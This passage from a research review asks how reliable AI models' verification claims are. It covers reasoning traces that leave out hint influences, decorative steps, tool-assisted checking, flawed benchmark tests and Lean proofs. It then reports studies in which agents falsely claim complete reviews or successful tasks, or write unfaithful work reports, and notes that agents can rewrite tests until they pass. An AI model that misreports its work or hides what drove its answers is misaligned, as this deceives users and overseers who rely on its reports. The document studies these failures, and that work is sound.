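To count right answers with wrong steps, researchers need a judge that reads the steps and doesn't just approve any solution with the right result. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests AI judges for this. Its researchers made altered copies of 720 correctly answered solutions. Some copies had damaged reasoning but a right answer, so a judge that looks only at the final answer will pass them. Others had sound reasoning but a wrong answer. In others, the researchers replaced every mention of the right value with the same wrong number.

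A step can also be correct but have no influence on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested this by slightly changing the numbers in one step, asking the model for its answer at that point, and measuring how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average size of the two shifts.

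The second test is needed because a recheck that confirms a settled result shouldn't change the answer. Suppose that altering a recheck lowers the probability of the answer from 98 to 97 percent when the earlier steps are sound, but from 30 to 10 percent when they have been corrupted. The shifts are 0.01 and 0.20, so the score is 0.105. The model can evidently use this recheck to recover from earlier mistakes, even though it didn't need to when the earlier steps were sound. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less.

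On competition mathematics problems, about a third of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, were decorative, as were nearly 60 percent of those by Qwen3.6-35B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were rechecks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier working, and the model gave a wrong answer despite a correct recheck in the trace. The threshold for calling a step decorative is somewhat arbitrary, and the method may miss some of the ways a step can matter. But deleting the half of the steps with the lowest scores barely affected accuracy, while deleting those with the highest scores quickly lowered it.

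A recheck that did not affect the model's answer can still be a good argument for that answer, since a reader who follows it and finds it correct has learned something about the answer. The recheck is misleading only in suggesting that the model relied on it.

Traces can also leave out signs of error that researchers can detect inside the model but a reader of the text can't see. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to predict whether a trace was correct. It gave a correct trace a higher score than a wrong one 95 percent of the time. But the models' stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues couldn't use the internal signal to repair errors, whereas Phan and colleagues report that amplifying a similar signal helped models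 find their mistakes.

### Influences that a trace leaves out

Most experiments on faithfulness give a model a hint and check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin's team added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

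In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the method to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace was not a sign of fuller disclosure. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

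Young repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. Models switched 10,276 times with the five hints added as text, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each of those traces acknowledged relying on the hint. In a second method, a trace counted as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain keywords, and a panel of three other models judged the remaining traces.

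| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

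Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 counted 70 percent of the traces as acknowledging the hint. The share ranged from 40 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model.

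The figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Nearly every trace influenced by the professor's opinion mentioned a professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half acknowledged that the answer depended on that opinion. A mention is still useful because it shows the reader that the model processed the opinion.

Some of the apparent concealment may also be due to chance. A model that is unsure of its answer may pick a different option the second time for reasons unrelated to the hint, leaving it nothing to acknowledge. The sixth hint, which only reordered the options so that the wrong one came first, produced 186 switches, compared with 650 for the claim about an earlier conversation. If the 186 are a rough guide to how often models switch anyway, up to 29 percent of the switches in the table's first row may have had nothing to do with the hint. That would explain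 some, but fewer than half, of the missing acknowledgements.

These experiments test whether a trace omits something, so they bear on some verification claims more than others. If a trace shows the model multiplying two numbers twice, it contains a second multiplication, whatever else it leaves out. A claim to have confirmed the user's own figure is much less reliable, because the model may have started from that figure. Anthropic's researchers saw this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it a hard problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, finding steps that would lead to the hinted result. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, they found internal signs of the intermediate step the model described, the square root of 64.

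The same thing can happen when the hint is right. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. The resulting argument may be sound, but it doesn't independently confirm the answer. Someone who wants a model to check a result can avoid the problem by asking the question in a new conversation without giving the result.

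### When a model needs its trace

The hint experiments use questions that a model can answer without much work, since a hint lets it pick an option immediately. Some researchers reply that traces are more informative when the task is too hard to do without them, because the model then has to write down the intermediate results it will use. Young credits Baker and colleagues with the related argument that a trace need not mirror a model's computation exactly to help someone monitor its behaviour. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, whose title makes the same point: *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness."*

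When Dang and colleagues forced models to guess without a reasoning trace, accuracy fell sharply on hard problems. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 77 percent with a trace to 3 percent without one, and QwQ-32B's fell from 73 percent to zero. On a simple letter-counting task, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell less, from 99 percent to 56 percent. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out its reasoning, what it writes must contribute to its answer.

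A model's need to write out its reasoning on a hard problem is a good reason to trust that the trace contains much of the real work, but not that every line matters. Zhao and colleagues found decorative steps mixed in with the ones that mattered even on competition problems, and readers can't tell which are which from the text. A trace the model needs can also be incomplete. The model may have to write out a long calculation and still leave out that it chose the method because it led to the answer the user expected.

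The reply therefore supports the recheck of a long calculation more than a closing remark that everything has been verified. If the model used the rechecked figure in later steps, the check probably contributed to the answer. No later step depends on the closing remark, because it comes after the work is finished.

### What a summary leaves out

All of this evidence comes from full traces, which users of many commercial models don't see. Answers can omit much of what the traces contain. In Young's study, keywords connected with the hint appeared on average in about 87.5 percent of the influenced models' traces but only 28.6 percent of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3.5-27B, at 99 and 80 percent.

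Keyword counts are crude, and an answer normally leaves out most of the trace that led to it. A summary of the trace also differs from the answer, and Young didn't test how often summaries mention hints. But a summary has to omit most of the trace, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell whether it leaves out a failed check, a conflicting result or an influence the model had acknowledged.

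A summary also weakens the argument for the answer. If it replaces two multiplications with "verified the product," the reader gets another verification claim instead of steps to test. Asking the model to write out the calculation in its answer can give the reader steps to test, but they aren't a record of the original reasoning, because the model writes them afresh and they may differ from the hidden trace.

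## Experiments that add tools, tests and proof checkers

When a model rereads its answer, it relies on the same training that produced it, and usually on the same interpretation of the question. A calculator may have a bug and a web page may be out of date, but those errors have a different source, so they are unlikely to match the model's. Tool output can therefore expose a mistake that the model would miss however many times it reread its answer.

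If the model that answers 99,142 for 347 × 286 calls a calculator, the harness adds the calculator's output, 99,242, to the conversation. The model's next words then depend on a figure that it didn't produce and that contradicts its answer, and it revises the answer to 99,242. It can repeat these steps until its answer and the output agree.

The model still chooses the inputs, though. If it misread 286 as 283 at the start, it may well send 283 to the calculator, and the result will then match the wrong answer.

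### CRITIC with and without its tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this loop. For factual questions, the model answered and then wrote a search query. The software returned up to 400 characters from the top Google result, and the model used that text to criticise its answer before answering again. This process ran for up to three rounds. For mathematics, the model wrote a short program, and the software ran it and returned the result or an error message.

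They repeated the experiments without the tools. On factual questions, the instructions stayed the same, but the model made up the search results itself. On mathematics problems, it received no output from running the program. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in some of these tests.

| Model | Test | First answer | Rechecked without the tool | Rechecked with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
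| GPT-3.5 | AmbigNQ (facts) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA (combining facts) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | AmbigNQ (facts) | 44.2 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K (arithmetic) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | TabMWP (sums from tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | TabMWP (sums from tables) | 64.6 | 84.9 | 87.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | SVAMP (arithmetic) | 84.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 |

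Search accounted for most of the gain on the factual questions, but running the program added much less on the arithmetic problems. On TabMWP, both models made most of their gain without running the program, and on SVAMP, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points whether or not the program was run. This is probably because a search can supply a fact the model doesn't have, while the interpreter only runs the program the model wrote. A program based on a misunderstanding runs without an error message and returns a wrong number, and the model has nothing to compare that number with. Gou and colleagues conclude that external feedback is crucial, but their results support this better for facts than for arithmetic.

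They also asked models to continue a text without producing anything offensive. The feedback came from Perspective, a program that scores text for toxicity. The share of prompts for which GPT-3.5 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 19 to 4 percent with this feedback, and rose to 22 percent without it. But Perspective also graded the final texts, so the result shows mainly that a model can revise its text to satisfy a tool. The same caution applies to any agent that reports passing a check after using that check to guide its revisions.

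### Replaying an answer with different evidence

Removing the tool, as in CRITIC, changes the conversation's text and possibly its course, as well as the evidence. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, changed only the evidence. He gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, small tables of five candidates and asked whether exactly one qualified. One relevant entry was missing. He told the model to treat a missing entry as unknown, not false, and not to guess, and he gave it the tool call that would retrieve the entry. The model could name a candidate or reply "not established."

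The model made the call in 469 of its 512 first responses, but in 33 it named a candidate without checking. In one of these, the model wrote in its trace that the missing entry could change the result, then treated the entry as a "no" because it couldn't confirm a "yes." Some of the 33 answers could have been right by luck. Bronder counted an answer as unsupported if some possible value of the missing entry would have made it wrong, so he didn't need to know the hidden value.

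His software then restored each conversation to the point just after the unsupported answer and continued it three times, with a different tool reply each time.

| What the tool reply meant | Model kept its answer | Model withdrew its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The entry rules the answer out | 0 | 33 |
| The entry supports the answer | 33 | 0 |
| The tool found no value | 33 | 0 |

The three replies had the same format and length and differed in one character, a code that the original instructions had explained. The software used the same random seed each time. In most experiments with tools, the model gets an extra turn and a hint that something may be wrong along with the evidence, and either the turn or the hint could change its answer. Laban and colleagues' models changed many answers when a user merely expressed doubt. In Bronder's replays, the model got the extra turn every time, but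 it withdrew nothing when the tool found no value and kept every answer the evidence supported, so it wasn't withdrawing answers whenever a tool replied. Bronder rotated the codes between tables, which rules out a habit of withdrawing in response to a particular letter and leaves the content of the reply as the explanation.

After the informative replies, the model kept every right answer and no wrong ones, so its decision to keep an answer was excellent evidence that the answer was right. It kept every answer after the empty reply, so there the decision had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no evidence either way. The model could truthfully have said "I queried the record and stand by my answer" in both cases, so a reader also needs to know what the query returned.

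The tables were small and artificial, and a true repair rate as low as 91 percent could still produce 33 repairs out of 33. The raw records are not public. The rate of 33 skips in 512 is also weak evidence of how often models skip a check, because Gemma 4 31B, another open model, made the call every time, and on 29 of the 31 tables where Qwen skipped it, Qwen did so in only one of two attempts.

In an earlier trial with 64 tables, Bronder had the software fetch the missing entry whenever Qwen gave an unsupported answer, which happened 21 times. Qwen corrected all ten of the answers that were wrong and kept the eleven that were right by luck. Software can evidently enforce some checks without leaving the decision to the model, but only where it can recognise what is missing.

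A model that follows tool output can also follow output that is wrong. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) added one sentence to a source that three older open models could look up while answering factual questions. The sentence contained either the right answer or a wrong one of the same type. The models succeeded 19 to 26 percentage points more often with the right one. The experiment doesn't show how much of this difference came from the right answer helping and how much from the wrong one misleading.

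### Checking equations as the model writes them

In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) also had software, rather than the model, decide whether to check. While a model works through a mathematics problem, their software scans the text for completed equations. It finds them with regular expressions (fixed patterns for matching text) and skips definitions and equations that look like conditions to solve. It passes the rest to SymPy, a free algebra program, which calculates both sides, trying several numbers for any variables.

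If the two sides differ, the software stops the model and deletes everything after the faulty step. It then adds a sentence, phrased as the model's own thought, that gives the two values and suggests redoing the step. The software does this without a second model, at most three times per problem, and never supplies the right answer.

This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 62.4 to 68.0 percent on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each. Gemma-4-12B rose from 45.2 to 48.2 percent and Qwen3-4B from 23.4 to 24.8 percent. The models wrote 6 to 7 percent more text. Accuracy improved only among the answers in which the software had found a false equation.

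The detector can catch a mistake only if the model writes it as an equation that is false by itself. It does not use the question, so it cannot catch a misreading, a poor strategy or a mistake made in words. Depending on the model, it found a false equation in 22 to 72 percent of the wrong answers that models gave without its help. When it interrupted the model on such problems, 21 to 51 percent of the answers were correct.

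The detector also flags many answers that are right. It interrupted 53 percent of Qwen3-30B's answers, although that model got only 38 percent wrong without it. Even if it flagged 72 percent of the wrong answers, the highest rate among the three models, it must have flagged about two fifths of the right ones. Some of these flags will be false alarms, as when an equation holds only under the assumptions of the problem, and others will mark real slips that didn't affect the result. A clean report from this detector is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 at most.

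Accuracy can still rise because a false alarm only makes the model redo a step that it will probably get right again, as with Yu and colleagues' tiny models. But Elimelech and colleagues compared their method only with running the model without it. They didn't insert the same sentence after sound steps, as a control like Bronder's would require, so part of the gain could come from redoing steps in general.

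### Tests that pass wrong code and fail right code

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. "All tests pass" is therefore evidence that the code works on those inputs, provided the expected results are right.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for wrong code that had passed the benchmark's tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and writes a patch (a change to the code), and the benchmark runs tests on the patch that the agent has not seen.

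One of the problems was a bug in SymPy itself. Users who turned off automatic evaluation and created an ordinary point got an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not permitted, because in that mode the function for detecting imaginary numbers gave a positive result for every input. An agent called CodeStory removed the error by skipping the check in that mode, but the program then also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The fix still passed the benchmark's tests, which didn't include an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off. The developers' patch repaired the detection function.

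The benchmark validated each patch by running only the test files that the developers had changed when they fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues ran the projects' full test suites on patches from three agents and found that 7.8 percent of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed the full suite. They then looked for patches that behaved differently from the developers' and inspected a sample by hand. They estimate that about 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong. Those agents are now old, but the weakness is in the tests, so a wrong patch from a better agent can still pass.

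Tests can also fail correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4 percent of them.

In one case, the description called for a program that draws code diagrams to read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name failed before the tests could check its behavior. In another case, the description covered one bug in a SymPy function but the tests covered three, and models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two.

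OpenAI chose problems that o3 found hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. If all the other problems were sound, it would be about 16 percent. The audit shows that a failed test in an agent's report isn't proof of a fault in the code. An agent that treats every failure as a fault in its code may rewrite a correct patch until it passes a bad test.

Passing a faulty test may show something other than skill. One Django problem needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included the parameter, drawn from notes on a later release of Django, so the model had an advantage over an equally good programmer who hadn't seen those notes.

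### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

People wrote the benchmark's tests independently of the agents. In ordinary use, an agent often writes both the code and the tests. Running those tests still produces real output, but the model chose the expected results.

Suppose a shop wants a 10 percent discount on orders over £100, but the model writes code that applies it to orders of £100 or more. The model then writes a test that expects an order of exactly £100 to cost £90. The code returns £90, so the log records a real pass. The test would have caught a slip, such as taking off 1 percent instead of 10, but it misses the misunderstanding, as a reread would, because it is based on the same wrong reading of the request.

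Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write tests that would distinguish an agent's patch from the developers' patch, but some of the tests had wrong expected values. When a test failed with both patches, they returned the results and asked the model to repair the test so that it passed with the developers' version. This was sound because they trusted the developers' version as a reference. An agent that has only its own code lacks such a reference. When its test fails, either the code or the test may be wrong, and if the agent changes the expected value to match the code, the resulting pass is no evidence that the code is correct.

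A test is better evidence if its expected values come from outside the model, such as from the user's request, a published table or a trusted older version of the program. It also helps to run the test on the code before the fix. SWE-bench requires at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it, which excludes tests that would have passed anyway. An agent's log that shows both results is better evidence than one that shows only the pass.

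### What a proof checker checks

Proof checkers avoid the main weakness of tests, because a proof covers every case of a theorem, not just the cases someone tried. They also replace expert review, which is slow and fallible. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, concedes that correctness is hard to establish without such review.

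To use Lean, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows by fixed rules. How the author found the proof doesn't matter, and a model could have guessed every line. Lean will accept a proof that 347 × 286 = 99,242 and reject any attempt to prove that the product is 99,142. Unless the kernel has a bug, its miss rate is zero for the theorem as written.

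noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a commentary on proofs of this kind, lists three things that the kernel leaves open. One is what the proof assumes. An axiom is a statement that Lean takes as given, and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, rests on three standard ones. An author can declare others, including the very claim that needed proving. The command `#print axioms` lists what a theorem depends on, so a reader can find an addition in seconds.

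A proof can also have gaps. Authors can write `sorry` in place of a missing argument, and Lean will treat that step as proved, so everything built on it depends on the missing argument. A shortcut called `native_decide` is less serious, but it uses Lean's compiler for part of the checking, which means trusting more code than the kernel.

The hardest question to settle is whether the formal theorem means what the prose says. Lean will accept a proof that 347 × 268 = 92,996, which is true but doesn't answer a question about 347 × 286. In research mathematics, such slips can be hard to see. If someone copies a condition wrongly, a theorem might apply only to whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 5. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of anything about them. As noze points out, a person has to read the translation. This still saves the reader a lot of work, because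 a page of definitions is far easier to check than a hundred pages of argument.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has released mathematical results both with and without such proofs. In August 2026 it announced solutions to ten long-standing problems, all with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no `sorry`, and took this to mean that Lean had verified every step. The absence of `sorry` does rule out gaps marked that way, but a reader would still have to check the axioms and the statements.

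The October release was much larger and less uniform. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

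The first errors were found within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. The mistake invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. The company also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Lean would normally reject a formal proof containing a wrong sign, because the next step would no longer follow.

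Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the release, but that figure reflects only errors found so far, and mathematicians have had time to read only a small part of the release.

Reviewers have had mixed reactions since then. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, and worries most about the proofs that Lean has not checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. That is far below 42 percent, perhaps because coverage varies by field or because OpenAI has added proofs since. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought the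 company should have released the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

The working shown in a manuscript without a Lean proof helps only readers who can follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. For him, the manuscript was worth little more than a statement that a proof exists.

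The number of attempts matters too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 of 4,000 attempts produce a sound proof and that a review in prose lets through 5 percent of the 3,600 flawed ones. Then 180 of the 580 proofs that pass, or 31 percent, would be wrong. Even a good review that misses only one flawed proof in twenty isn't good enough when flawed attempts greatly outnumber sound ones. Lean avoids this problem for theorems that are stated faithfully, because it misses almost no flawed proofs. Infobae reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help others estimate how large the problem is for other theorems.

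A complete Lean proof is evidence only about the theorem, not about how the proof was produced. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can replicate the results.

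## Comparisons of agents' reports with the record of what they did

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a final report of what it did and the results. Researchers can compare that report with the harness's log. For each claim, they identify the tool call that would support it, then look for that call and its output. To support "All tests pass", the log must show that the agent ran the tests after its last change to the code and that the output contained no failures.

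Sometimes the log contradicts a claim, as when an agent reports reading 240 files but 239 of them never appear in any tool output. Other claims have no support in the log. If an agent reports passing tests and the log has no test run, the tests may still have passed in an earlier session. Some studies count only contradicted claims and others include unsupported ones, which makes their rates hard to compare. Checking reports against logs also doesn't measure the quality of the work, since an agent can describe a failure accurately or exaggerate a success.

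### Reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' claims to have read everything they were given. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a large collection of files and writes a short brief. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the set-up of a company's servers (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240), and plan a software team's next round of work from its backlog (519). The instructions did not pressure the agents to cheat, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review.

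Eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ran in their developers' own command-line programs, and four open models ran in Claude Code. Each task's files fit within every commercial model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so lack of room doesn't explain why those models skipped files. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

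To measure which files each agent had seen, a program listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file of the task. It counted the file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool output. An agent therefore got credit for a file even if it only searched the whole collection for a word and saw one of those lines among the matches. The rule is deliberately lenient, so an agent can hardly claim to have read a file that the program counted as untouched.

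Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, compared each incomplete run's report with the list of touched and untouched files. Agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of these runs, did not mention the untouched files in 27.5 percent, and admitted leaving files out in 19.6 percent. The table gives these results as shares of all runs, along with how often agents missed defects the researchers had planted in the files.

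| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proof files and reported reading all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample". It had touched 175, and one of the other 46 contained the only planted defect it missed. Agents that had seen less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had seen nearly all of it.

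Even if every agent that touched all the files also said so, only 366 of 775 claims of a complete review would be true, or 47 percent. By comparison, 32 percent of all runs touched every file. The likelihood ratio for such a claim is therefore at most 1.9, and probably lower, because some agents that touched everything described their work without claiming to have read every file.

Models differed in how they misreported. Claude Opus 5 skipped files in 61 runs, falsely claiming a complete review in 36 and admitting the gap in the other 25. Grok 4.6 made the false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in 54 it didn't mention the skipped files. The share of incomplete runs with either kind of misleading report ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

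A report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But compiling a file doesn't show the model what is in it, and the model had touched only 136 of them.

The judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91 percent of the incomplete runs. When its verdicts differed, it was usually over whether a report had made a false claim or only left something out, which doesn't affect the figure that combines the two. Repetition shows that the judge is consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

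### Why agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects

The planted defects included a service that stored full card numbers and a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. An agent reported a defect 83 percent of the time when it had seen all the lines needed to recognise it, and 2 percent of the time when it had not. Leaving files unread therefore makes an agent miss more defects. A false claim to have read everything doesn't add to the misses, but it takes away the reader's reason to check the unread files.

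Agents that admitted gaps had the worst figure, 76.8 percent, but this doesn't show that an agent that admits a gap misses more than one that hides it on the same task. Smyth and colleagues don't explain the figure, and point out only that these agents had told their readers the review was incomplete. The mix of tasks may explain part of it. Agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where defects were generally harder to detect, so hard defects probably count for more in that row of the table. The comparison between 58.2 and 32.4 percent needs the same caution, because those figures also pool five unequal tasks.

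In 17.8 percent of the runs in which the agent touched every file, it saw less than half of the lines. Agents that touched every file still missed nearly a third of the defects.

An agent can also read a faulty passage and fail to check it. The researchers asked a model to sign off on a single flawed proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof and, in its report, restated the faulty step in the correct form from the usual version of the argument. It also claimed in those reports that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification. The faulty step was the only one without a justification. A log can't expose this kind of false claim, because it shows only that the file reached the model.

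### Reviews shared among several agents

Some harnesses let an agent hand parts of a job to subagents, copies of a model that work separately and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other. A file counted as touched even if only a subagent had touched it.

Delegation made the reviews more thorough, raising the average share of files touched from 87 to 97 percent and the share of defects reported from 50 to 70 percent. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with a misleading report rose from 81 to 94 percent.

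Delegation still produced fewer misleading reports, 183 instead of 276, because far fewer reviews were incomplete (195 instead of 342, out of 600 each). Admissions that a review was incomplete fell much more steeply, from 66 to 12. A coordinating agent may see only its subagents' summaries and so have little way of knowing that one of them skipped a file, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. A review by several agents is more likely to be complete, but the lack of an admitted gap is even weaker evidence than usual that nothing was skipped.

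OverclaimBench covers only five tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed them mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse. They deliberately made the tasks demanding, partly because smaller and simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general. A model may also act differently when it recognises a test.

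### Success claims checked against a database

In customer service, the database shows whether an agent cancelled a reservation, whereas a reviewing task has no single outcome to look up. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied what agents said after failing customer service tasks. He uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it hasn't.

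The main data are 9,876 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which eight families of models served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. Advani classified the closing messages of these failures by their wording. By this rule, 36 percent falsely claimed success, with phrases such as "has been processed", 44 percent admitted failure, with phrases such as "I'm unable to", and the rest were unclear. He checked 200 of the messages by hand and agreed with the rule on 91.5 percent of them.

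The share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning traces tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. Assuming that every successful conversation ended with a success claim gives upper limits on the claim's likelihood ratio of about 8 for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 for Qwen. As with the robot-control agents of CodeActionBench, a success claim can be fair evidence from one model and almost none from another.

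The setting mattered even more. False successes made up 45 percent of failures for the airline and just under half for the shop, but only 3 percent for the telecom company. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, so an agent that wrongly announces a repair may hear that it hasn't worked, and can try again or hand the customer over to a person. On the same generous assumption, a success claim in the telecom tasks has a likelihood ratio of up to about 30, compared with about 2 in the other two settings.

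The customer's check may not explain the whole difference. There was only one such setting, with 15 false successes, and its tasks also differed from those in the other settings. Advani offers the explanation as a hypothesis.

He found the same pattern in AppWorld, where agents handle email, payments and music through programs and then record "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8 percent of the failed attempts that had a recorded verdict. The models, which included GPT-4o, are old, and Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded success on finishing, since a verdict that never varies is uninformative. One could often recognise a false success from the log, which contained many calls that looked things up but none that changed anything. A reader who sees "I've updated your playlist" can check the log for the call that updated it.

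### Reports to real developers

Researchers set all of these tasks, whereas SWE-chat is a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers ran on their own projects and agreed to have logged. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws two samples from it.

One was a random sample of sessions, which yielded 435 work reports. An author compared each report with the log of the work before it, and another verified the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what the records established. The absence of a test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

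The unfaithful claims tended to cluster in the same reports. Yang and colleagues could settle nearly six claims per report, and their detector's reported precision and recall imply that about a fifth of those claims were unfaithful. If the unfaithful claims had been scattered at random, roughly 70 percent of reports would have contained at least one. Instead, most reports had none, and 100 of the 162 affected reports had more than one. A developer who catches one unfaithful claim in a report therefore has good reason to doubt the others.

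The other sample consisted of cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Since models often give way under challenge whether or not they were right, the researchers also compared the claims with the logs, and classified 339 for which the records settled what had gone wrong. Some claims fell into more than one group:

| Type of unfaithful claim | Share of 339 |
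|---|---|
| Overstated success, such as "done" when part of the work was missing | 69.3% |
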